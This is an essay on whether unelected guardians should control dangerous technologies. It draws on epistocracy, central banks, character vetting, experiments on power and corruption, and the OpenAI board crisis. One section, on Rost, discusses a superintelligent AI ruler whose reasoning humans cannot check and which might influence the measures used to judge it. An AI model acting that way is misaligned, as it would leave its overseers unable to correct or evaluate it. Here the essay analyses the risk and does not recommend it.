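The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts with what people are entitled to expect from their rulers, and he compares voters to a jury. If the jurors in a murder trial sleep through the evidence, or convict because they dislike the defendant's face, they wrong the defendant even if the court picked them fairly and each had an equal vote. Brennan argues that ignorant and irrational voters wrong their fellow citizens in the same way, because everyone has to live under the government those voters choose.

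According to Caplan's Bet On It post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan concludes that incompetent voters should not be allowed to vote. He claims only that this would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. His argument avoids Estlund's question about bosses because it rests on the claim that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowing more gives people a right to rule.

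High stakes make his argument stronger. People can put up with a bad parking rule, but an incompetent decision about nuclear weapons could kill them. If citizens really are too ignorant to judge such a decision, having an equal say in it is little comfort.

Brennan, however, does not propose guardians. His main idea is a competence test that any adult could take, somewhat like a driving test. He has also considered extra votes for people who pass, a lottery that selects voters who then receive training, and a council that could veto laws. Nobody would pick the voters by name, millions of people could qualify, and elections would continue. The council comes closest to guardianship, but anyone who passed its exam could join, and it could not make laws or issue orders.

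His argument also gives guardians only limited support, because it gives a reason to take power away from incompetent people but doesn't say who should have it instead. Guardians would have to show competence at every kind of decision they made, including moral ones, and Dahl's doubts would apply to them in full. The exam faces Estlund's objection, because the people who pass might share a bias that the exam's designers have missed.

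High stakes do not clearly favour handing decisions to a few people. American courts require a unanimous jury to convict someone of murder, and they allow appeals. These rules protect the defendant without anyone having to find an unusually wise judge.

### Central banks and constitutional courts

Democracies already give great power to unelected officials. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election and leave the inflation for later. Constitutional courts can strike down laws that a majority wants. Defenders of guardians cite both as evidence that such arrangements work. Whether central bankers and judges are guardians in the strict sense depends on who appoints them, how narrow their task is, and how hard it is to take their power back.

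| Institution | Who appoints its members? | How long do they serve? | Who can remove a member? | How can elected politicians take power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve Board | The president, with the Senate's approval | 14 years | The president, for cause | Congress can change its task by ordinary law |
| Executive board of the European Central Bank | National leaders in the European Council | 8 years, not renewable | The EU's Court of Justice, if the bank's own governing bodies ask | All EU countries must agree to change the treaty |
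| US Supreme Court | The president, with the Senate's approval | Life | Congress, by impeachment | A constitutional amendment, or an ordinary law if the ruling only interpreted one |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | The two houses of parliament, half each, by two-thirds majorities | 12 years, not renewable | The federal president, if the court authorises it | Two-thirds of both houses can amend most of the constitution |

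The Federal Reserve is a case of delegation because Congress gave it a task and can change it. New Zealand's parliament has used this kind of power. It told the central bank in 2018 to consider employment as well as inflation, and a new parliament reversed this in 2023. The European Central Bank is closer to guardianship because a single country can block a change to the treaty that governs it. Even so, its main task is limited to keeping prices stable, and its board members must leave after eight years.

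*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why central banks can be very independent and still answer to the public. They publish minutes, their heads testify before legislators, and politicians eventually choose their successors. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. For example, a bank that is secretive about its reasoning may still have to explain a bad result to a committee whose own economists understand the subject.

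Constitutional courts are harder to classify. A constitutional amendment to reverse a US Supreme Court ruling needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so the public often cannot overturn the decision. The House of Representatives has impeached only one justice, and the Senate acquitted him in 1805. In Germany, no amendment may abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and the constitutional court can enforce that rule even against a two-thirds majority.

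Courts act as guardians on these questions, but they must wait for somebody to bring a case, they publish their reasons, and they depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. They mostly stop things from happening, so a board that could only veto the release of a dangerous technology would resemble them more than a board that could use it.

Neither central banks nor the US Supreme Court shows that anyone can reliably pick people of good character. Politicians choose central bankers mainly for their expertise, and American presidents choose justices largely for their legal views. If these institutions work well, much of the reason is that their tasks are narrow and their power is checked. Anthropic's trust lacks most of those checks, since its members choose their successors and no elected official can change its task.

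Central bankers are also easier to judge than guardians of a dangerous technology would be. Everyone can see the inflation rate, and a bad one shows up within a few years. A board guarding against a rare catastrophe has no comparable number. If its carelessness created a 2% risk of disaster each year, it would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its members could then claim a perfect record, and the public could not easily tell good judgment from luck.

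### A ruler who really does know more

Dahl could argue that nobody knew enough to be a guardian because all the candidates were human. Rost asks what happens to this argument if the ruler is a superintelligent AI. He makes the case as favourable to the AI as he can by assuming that it has a limited task, tries to carry it out, needs periodic reauthorisation, and works under a constitution that lets human institutions override it.

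Rost concludes that Dahl's critique depends partly on human limits. A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no guardian could have. The case against guardians would then have to rest on arguments such as Estlund's and Pettit's, which do not depend on the rulers being ignorant.

Rost thinks these arguments face a new problem, because they assume that people can roughly follow what their rulers are doing. Citizens cannot judge the AI's reasons if no human could follow them, and they cannot effectively contest a decision if they cannot tell whether it is wrong. The separate checks used on a central bank might fail together when applied to such an AI, because publishing its reasoning, questioning it and threatening to replace it all require somebody who can tell whether it has done a good job.

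People sometimes trust an authority they don't understand because it gets good results, and Rost regards this as the most promising defence of an AI ruler. But he points out that the AI might influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. A human judge who uses a computer's advice is in a safer position. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of whether an offender would commit another crime, but it required warnings about the program's limits and did not allow the prediction to determine the sentence.

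An obvious objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so an incomprehensible ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a ruler must be understandable to be legitimate, which a defender of AI rule would deny.

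More of Dahl's argument holds up than Rost suggests. A superintelligence might estimate the chance of war under Dahl's two nuclear strategies far better than any general, but the choice between them would still depend on values. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers might expect the AI to make the right choice too. But reasonable people could dispute its answer, so Estlund's question would still apply.

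### What evidence could settle

Dahl's case depends heavily on facts, such as whether well-informed citizens judge risks worse than specialists do, how often overseers catch a bad decision in time, and whether they can dismiss the people who made it. If democratic control of a technology carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and guardians reduced it to 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years would fall from about 40% to about 5%. That reduction would be a powerful argument for guardians. But if the guardians also brought a 1% annual risk of permanent tyranny, the chance of tyranny over the same period would be about 40%. Nobody has reliable estimates of these risks, though better evidence could narrow the range.

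Rost notes that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Public opinion matters too, but the signatories are self-selected, so the total cannot show what most people want.

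Even a large majority in favour of a particular group of guardians would only partly justify giving them power. Voters would be delegating if they could later change their minds, but if the choice were irreversible, today's majority would be giving away the choices of people who voted against the guardians and of people not yet born. A popular list of guardians would also fail Estlund's condition if a minority had reasonable doubts about the people on it.

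No evidence could settle whether being right entitles someone to rule, or whether living under a kind master is wrong in itself. If guardians were certain to make every decision as well as anyone could, some people would gladly accept them, but others would still want the power to dismiss them, an objection that better decisions would not answer.

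## Whether ethically reliable people can be identified in advance

The question of whether good guardians would have a right to rule arises only if someone can identify them. Those choosing the guardians need a test of ethical reliability that works before the candidates have power, since it may be impossible to remove a guardian afterwards. The test also has to work on ambitious people, who have the most to gain from passing and will try to learn what the choosers want to see.

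### How good a test would have to be

Suppose every candidate is either reliable or unreliable, and a test passes 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. The share of passing candidates who are reliable depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates who are reliable. If 100 out of 1,000 candidates are reliable, 90 of them pass, but so do 90 of the 900 unreliable ones, so only half of those who pass are reliable. If 500 are reliable, 450 of them pass along with 50 unreliable ones, so 90% of those who pass are reliable.

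Now suppose the choosers pick five guardians at random from those who pass.

| Reliable candidates before the test | Reliable among those who pass | Chance that at least three of five guardians are reliable | Chance that all five are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.5% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 59% |

The last column matters most if one guardian can do the damage alone, for instance by stealing a dangerous model's weights. Even in the table's best case, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is unreliable.

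Nobody knows how common ethically reliable people are, and the answer depends on how much the choosers demand of them. Many people would return a lost wallet, but far fewer might give up absolute power.

A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Reliable people are nine times as likely to pass each test as unreliable people, so each pass would multiply the odds that a candidate is reliable by nine. If 10% of candidates are reliable, the odds start at 1 to 9, become even after one pass, and rise to 9 to 1 after two. But an unreliable candidate who charmed the first interviewer will probably charm the second, so a second pass would raise the odds by less than this.

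The figures for five guardians also assume that the choosers' mistakes are independent. The mistakes won't be independent if the choosers share a blind spot, such as trusting people who talk like them. In the extreme case, the five guardians are all reliable or all unreliable. If 90% of those who pass are reliable, the chance of a reliable majority then drops from 99% to 90%, and the chance that all five are unreliable rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

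Faking does more harm. If half of all candidates are reliable, and half of the unreliable ones learn to pass as often as the reliable ones, the share of reliable people among those who pass falls from 90% to 64%. The chance that most of the five guardians are reliable falls from 99% to 75%. Great power may also attract more unreliable applicants, which would lower the share of candidates who are reliable.

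### Vetting people for secrets, pathogens and missiles

Governments have long experience with this problem because they have to decide whom to trust with secrets and weapons. One of their tools is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence for the US government, gives an example with ten spies among 10,000 employees. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

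The polygraph in that example is more accurate than the research supports. The National Research Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes, where a person lies about one incident and has little to lose. It found that the polygraph did much better than chance in such studies, but it called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". Screening employees is harder, because examiners have to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret. People can also learn to control the bodily signs the machine measures. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, though it might deter some spies or get them to confess. It also warned that agencies with too much faith in the test might relax their other precautions.

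The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, cut the number of employees it planned to screen by polygraph from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

A polygraph would be even less useful for choosing these people than for catching spies, who know they are hiding something. A candidate who sincerely believes that he would never abuse power can say so without lying, even if he is wrong.

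Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also face a risk from insiders. In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. In August 2008 the Justice Department attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist with clearance to work on anthrax, who had killed himself the month before. The case led to calls for stricter vetting, and the government asked its biosecurity advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), what to do.

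*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, lists traits the board wanted in people who handle dangerous pathogens, including emotional stability, sound judgment and resistance to coercion. The board looked for ways to measure these traits but found little evidence that the usual tests could identify a dangerous insider. Psychologists could often detect major mental illness, but the board thought detecting malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debt might make a scientist easier to bribe, but the board considered credit checks "essentially meaningless" because graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances.

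The board advised against a national vetting programme. It thought attentive managers and colleagues who report worrying behaviour would be more effective, though its evidence for this was mostly the opinion of the people it consulted. It was also reassured that fewer than 1% of applicants failed the existing federal check, and took this as a sign that laboratories were already turning away unsuitable people. But the failure rate would also be low if the check missed most dangerous people. In 2012 the government nevertheless decided to require suitability assessments for people with access to the most dangerous pathogens.

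Later findings make the anthrax case harder to interpret. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and in 2014 congressional auditors criticised the FBI's genetic and statistical methods. Ivins's clearance was a failure of vetting only if he was guilty, in which case better vetting might have stopped him. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that reviewed his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. However, the panel knew what he was accused of, which makes warning signs much easier to see.

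The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. Vetting can therefore fail, but its success rate is unknown because nobody can count the would-be spies whom agencies turned away.

The US military vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons, including their medical and personal records, and keeps monitoring them afterwards. In January 2014, the Air Force revealed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into drug use. At one point the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, said the officers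 had cheated to get the perfect scores they felt they needed for promotion, not to pass.

Cheating on a test is very different from misusing a missile, and no single officer could launch one. But the case shows that people who have passed serious vetting may still cheat if their colleagues do and their careers seem to depend on cheating. The officers' failures were also not independent, since they were giving one another the answers.

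### Whether experts on ethics behave better

If tests of character work badly, selectors might look for people who have spent their lives thinking about right and wrong. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) collected 18 comparisons between ethics professors and other academics. They checked voting records, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences, and sent professors more than 3,000 emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other fields.

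Fifteen of the comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Ethicists did worse in one, in which library books on ethics were more likely to be missing than other philosophy books. On two measures of charitable giving, whether ethicists did better or worse depended on the comparison group. Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled almost all the data and found that ethicists broke the norms in 20.8% of about 8,500 observations, compared with 21.1% of about 9,600 for other philosophers. If the sample is representative, the true difference is probably less than two percentage points either way.

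The ethicists did have stricter opinions. In the same researchers' survey, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as other philosophers (33%).

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey in mainland China and again found few differences. Their results are less certain because only about 8% of the professors they contacted replied, and the professors reported on their own conduct. The paper also describes an earlier survey in German-speaking countries, where ethicists behaved no better on average but reported eating less meat.

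These studies mostly measure small courtesies and duties, and Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they did not test whether ethicists are better at resisting a false ideology. Someone who forgets to answer emails might still refuse to obey a tyrant. The findings don't show that everyone is equally good, but they suggest that an ethics professorship is poor evidence of ethical reliability. A board of moral philosophers would therefore need to be tested like anyone else.

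### What integrity tests can predict

Employers have tested honesty on a far larger scale. Some integrity tests ask applicants about their attitude to theft and their own past misconduct, while others measure related personality traits. In 2012, the management scholar Chad Van Iddekinge and his colleagues pooled 104 studies of such tests and found a correlation of 0.32 between scores and misconduct at work, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

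The correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.42 when employees reported their own behaviour, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. One likely reason is that people who lie on the test also lie about what they did later, while more candid people are truthful both times, which raises the correlation in self-reports. Employers' records leave out misconduct that nobody noticed, which lowers the correlation, so the true figure may lie between the two.

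Such correlations help little with picking one person. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.15, someone with an above-average score has about a 55% chance of behaving better than average. With a correlation of 0.42, the chance is 64%. The 90% chance in the illustration above would require a correlation of about 0.95.

A 2022 review led by the psychologist Paul Sackett re-estimated how well many hiring methods predict job performance. Interviews in which every candidate answers the same questions did best, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.31 for integrity tests and 0.19 for conscientiousness, the most useful of the standard personality traits. These figures are mostly based on supervisors' ratings, so they don't show whether the methods can identify people who would act ethically as guardians, with no supervisor.

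A test with a modest correlation is still useful to a shop that hires a thousand cashiers, because a small drop in theft pays for the test. The people choosing five guardians cannot average out their mistakes over so many hires.

### Who chooses the choosers

Somebody also has to decide what counts as passing, and that person must be reliable too. If a committee picks the guardians, someone has to pick the committee, and if a second committee does that, its members must also be chosen by someone reliable.

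Guardians who choose their own successors, as in Szilard's Bund or Anthropic's trust, have to identify reliable people again in every generation. Suppose each member picks one successor, and reliable members pick a reliable person 90% of the time, while unreliable members do so 20% of the time. If the first members are all reliable, on average 90% of the second generation will be, then 83% of the third and 78% of the fourth, with the share falling towards 67%. If the first members are all unreliable, the share rises towards 67% instead. The founders' reliability therefore matters less over time, provided that unreliable members sometimes pick reliable people. If they never did, the share of reliable members would eventually fall to zero.

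Google faced a different part of the problem in 2019, although it was only choosing advisers. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, by its head of global affairs (Walker, 2019), announced on 26 March a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year. They included a philosopher, a former diplomat and several AI researchers. *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, by one of those researchers (Bryson, 2019), lists the criteria Google said it had used. Google wanted knowledge it lacked and a wide range of people. Its other two criteria were close to a test of character, since it wanted members who would say exactly what they thought, but who would also listen and change their minds when they learned something new.

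Google employees soon objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They cited her posts against a bill to ban discrimination based on gender identity and sexual orientation, CNN (2019) reported. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's copy of their letter, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), lists 2,476 authors. They accused Google of a "version of 'ethics'" that put closeness to power above the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. They wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of such decisions. According to DevClass, they also complained that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended her as providing "diversity of thought".

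Like James, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company making autonomous systems for the defence industry, was a contentious choice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within a week because he doubted that the council was the right forum, according to Mobile World Live. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. Bryson writes that the members were to spend a whole day at that meeting on a policy for face recognition.

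Google and the protesters disagreed about which opinions a person may hold and still be fit to give ethical advice, so nobody had to show that James was dishonest or easy to corrupt. Google wanted a range of political views, while the protesters wanted protection for the people they thought AI was most likely to harm. A more accurate test of character could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides wanted it to select different people.

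The case doesn't show that every such council must fail. The employees behind the letter were only about 2.5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, and more determined managers might have kept the council going. But the fight was over eight part-time advisers with no power to decide anything. People would have much more reason to fight over the members of a body with final control of a technology.

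An election or a lottery can end the regress of who chooses the choosers, because neither depends on someone who can recognise good people. Somebody still has to write the rules, but can do so without knowing who will win. However, the guardians' authority is supposed to come from their being better than other people, and winning an election or a lottery doesn't show that they are.

### The defenders' replies

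Defenders can answer that it is enough to keep out the worst people, even if the best can't be found. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep power from people who are extremely manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic, and they give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

They are partly right, because even a poor test is worth using if rejecting good candidates does little harm. Losing 1,598 loyal employees to catch eight spies would have done the Energy Department too much harm. But someone choosing five guardians from 10,000 candidates could reject all 1,606 who failed and still have thousands left. Suppose 2% of candidates are malevolent, and a test catches half of them but also rejects a tenth of everyone else. The chance that a group of five includes at least one malevolent person then falls from about 10% to about 5%.

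Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a clever malevolent person can easily fool today's interviews and questionnaires. Many studies of psychopaths use prisoners, who by definition got caught. The most dangerous people may have enough self-control to stay out of prison and seem selfless. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues, though a manipulative person may have charmed them too. They also hope that brain scans could one day show whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain. To develop such a test, researchers would need people already known to have this trait, and most of them would again be people who had failed to hide it. A government could also abuse the test by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

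A further limit to this reply is that rejecting sadists leaves mostly ordinary people, some of whom would be vain, easily led, or so sure of a cause that they would sacrifice others to it. Excluding the worst candidates is a good rule for filling any powerful office, but it does not show that those who remain deserve more power than the rest of us.

Another reply is that a long record is better evidence than any test. Few people can pretend for 30 years, and colleagues see how someone behaves when tired, angry or losing. The NSABB had doubts about tests but considered past work and conduct a useful guide to future behavior. It recommended speaking to former employers instead of relying on letters of reference. Plato's lifelong trials are based on the same idea.

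Judging candidates by their past conduct is probably the best method available, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an unreliable person has a 5% chance each year of being caught doing something disqualifying. After 20 years, about 36% of unreliable people would still have a clean record. If half of all candidates were unreliable, about a quarter of those with clean records would be unreliable. Most people also build their records under bosses, laws and rivals that could punish them, so those records are weak evidence of how they would act if nobody could.

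Defenders of these proposals can point out that elections select poorly for character. Voters judge candidates from speeches and advertisements, and some seem to like ruthless leaders, as Althaus and Baumann note. They still think democracies probably choose more trustworthy leaders than other systems do, but add that picking leaders at random might be better than a fierce contest if the contest favours the ruthless.

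The complaint about elections is fair, but voters can correct a bad choice at the next one. Defenders of guardians whom nobody can dismiss therefore have to show that their selection method is much better than an election.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

Researchers would get better evidence by testing people before they gain real power and then recording how they use it. Mayors, judges and police chiefs would be suitable subjects because there are many of them and they have some freedom to abuse their positions. The researchers would have to keep the scores secret so that nobody treated high scorers differently. They should also pay some volunteers to fake good character, to find out how easily an ambitious person could pass.

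Those selecting people for their ethics would need a way to find misconduct that did not depend on complaints. Brazil provided a model in 2003, when its federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by lottery. Such audits catch some mayors who would otherwise have kept a clean record.

The study would have to be large. If 10% of unreliable people pass the test, estimating that share to within about five percentage points would require results from about 140 people who later abused their power. If one official in ten abuses power, researchers would have to test and follow about 1,400 officials. That would be expensive but possible, and it would cost far less than the damage from one mistake with a dangerous technology.

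A test would be a poor basis for choosing guardians if it could not predict which mayors took bribes. Success would greatly strengthen the case for guardians, but it would not establish how people behave with unchecked power, because mayors know that auditors may come and that voters can remove them. Researchers could not safely give hundreds of people unchecked control of a weapon to see who misused it.

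## Whether guardians stay reliable once they hold power

Even a perfect test of character would only show what candidates were like on the day they took it. Guardians might hold a dangerous technology for decades, and even well-chosen ones could act badly twenty years later, when others might be unable to remove them.

Guardians can fail without becoming greedy or cruel. President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, and his wife and doctor hid how ill he was. He could do little of the work, but he stayed in office for another 17 months.

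### Experiments on power and conduct

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. His claim is hard to prove from the records of real rulers, because people who are already corrupt may be more eager to gain power. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with students at a Swiss business school. In the first, 162 students became leaders and decided anonymously how to divide money with followers in the same room. A leader with one follower started with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more so that the follower lost 60. Selfish choices therefore always shrank the total. Some leaders had three followers, who split the loss between them. Some leaders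 could also take 150 points and cause a loss of 180.

| Options open to the leader | Chance of a selfish choice with one follower | Chance of a selfish choice with three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39% | 61% |
| Four, including the most selfish | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders. Before it began, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed a selfish choice, and the researchers announced this. Each leader then made 15 decisions. After the fifth, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and after the tenth they could also take the 150 points. Among leaders who had rejected selfish choices beforehand, 81% of those given more power made at least one selfish choice in their last ten decisions, compared with 53% of the others.

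Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first. But they found no sign that these leaders resisted the effect of greater power better than anyone else. Only 72 leaders were given more power, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from honesty. Power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone, but it also affected those with low levels, so a hormone test would not identify people who are immune.

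The design makes it impossible to fully separate a change in character from a bigger temptation, because the most powerful leaders could take three times as much. Leaders with three followers also did less harm to each of them. These objections matter less for guardians, who would also face bigger temptations and could spread the harm over millions of people. A more serious limit is that the leaders were students, with an average age of about 21, who earned an average of $59 in the second experiment and had no career at stake. But nobody could catch or dismiss them, which makes them more like guardians whom nobody can remove than like elected politicians.

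Katherine DeCelles, a management professor at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured "moral identity", or how important being caring, fair and generous is to a person's sense of self. In their experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from what they were told was a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's odds of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

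After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. DeCelles and her colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults. Among those with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week, while among those with a strong moral identity they were less likely to.

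If this is right, the people choosing guardians could look for candidates whom power improves. But the students only recalled having power, and the adults reported on themselves.

Later research gives reasons to distrust experiments that ask people to recall having power. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, compared this method with giving people real power in an online study of 1,632 people. Some participants wrote about a time they had power, while others controlled how many lottery tickets five strangers received. Those who wrote about power were more likely to guess what the researchers were testing, so they may have acted as they thought powerful people should. Power made participants say they were slightly more willing to take risks, but it had no significant effect on the risks they took when their choices had real consequences.

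*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered experiments. In two, the usual exercises failed to make people feel significantly more powerful. A modified exercise worked in the third, but the researchers found no evidence that feeling powerful changed how much people cared about their reputation.

None of these later studies tested cheating or theft, so they do not refute DeCelles. They do make the Swiss experiments more relevant to guardians, because the leaders in those experiments had real power over real money. But the Swiss results come from one business school, and the researchers want tests outside the laboratory. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links having less power to more lying to look good, which is a reason to be wary of what people say when they badly want to become guardians.

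### How a good group can drift

Nobody has measured how often reliable guardians go wrong. Suppose the chance is 3% each year, and that those who go wrong never recover. A guardian's chance of staying reliable for 20 years is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With a yearly chance of 1% it would be about 82%, and with 10% about 12%.

A group of five does little better than a single guardian if nobody replaces its members. If each has a 3% chance of going wrong each year, there is about a 58% chance that most of them are still reliable after 20 years. But suppose that at the end of each year the remaining guardians spot anyone who has gone wrong and replace that person with someone reliable. The group then loses its reliable majority only if at least three members go wrong in the same year. The chance of that happening within 20 years is about 0.5%.

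Co-option, in which a group picks its own new members, can therefore correct drift very well, but only while most members are reliable. Once three of the five have become unreliable, they can use the same power to replace the other two. And if the same pressure or belief changed all five at once, nobody would want to replace anyone, and the chance of a reliable group after 20 years would fall back to 54%. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so they could use that power either to correct drift or to entrench it.

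When a group's standards slip slowly, its members find the change especially hard to see. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers and engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals of shuttle booster rockets on several flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. They were skilled and had strong reasons to avoid a disaster, but outsiders who later compared the seals with the original design rules saw the problem more clearly.

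### The OpenAI board that could not use its power

The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had the formal power that many proposals would give guardians. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in any subject. In a 2026 trial, Altman testified that Musk had wanted to start with total control of any for-profit version and had promised to reduce it over time. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, and he answered that he might pass it to his children.

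Altman said he had doubted Musk's promise because founders rarely give up power over a successful company. Musk was a rival who was suing him, so Altman's account calls for some caution, but the same doubt about founders applies to Altman.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors' duty was to the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no right to replace them. Most of the directors held no shares.

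On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist and one of the four directors, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four left the board.

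OpenAI's employees had several reasons to want Sam Altman back as chief executive. Many were loyal to him or feared for their work, and the company had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors could dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff or make Microsoft stop recruiting them.

The 2026 trial added sworn evidence for the board's side. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Gold and Delouya report testimony that he had resisted the board's oversight and that Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence against him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She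 said no when asked whether he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

If this testimony is accurate, the directors had a strong case. A part-time board relies on the chief executive for much of what it knows about the company, so it cannot oversee one who misleads it. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any real communication with the board. She was not a neutral witness, since she now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had made a similar complaint in 2024.

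Murati's testimony also supported the board's critics. The directors made her interim chief executive, yet she wanted Altman to stay and pressed them for a fuller justification. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have been building the technology at a company with no such board, and OpenAI's directors would have lost oversight of their work. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

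Altman denies that he is dishonest. When a lawyer asked whether he was an honest person, he said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

The directors probably made their position worse by explaining so little. A detailed account might have kept some of the staff on their side, but the staff would still have had their shares and Microsoft's offer. Most critics of guardians fear that they will do harm because nobody can stop them, but guardians like OpenAI's may instead fail because they lack the power to stop others. An outsider would find it hard to predict which problem a given board will have, because both kinds of board may have the same formal powers.

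It is also unclear whether the staff's victory was bad. If the board had been reckless, people would now praise the employees for checking it. The employees' power to refuse did restrain the board, though they had no duty to the public and a lot of their own money at stake.

### The restructuring and the court case

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

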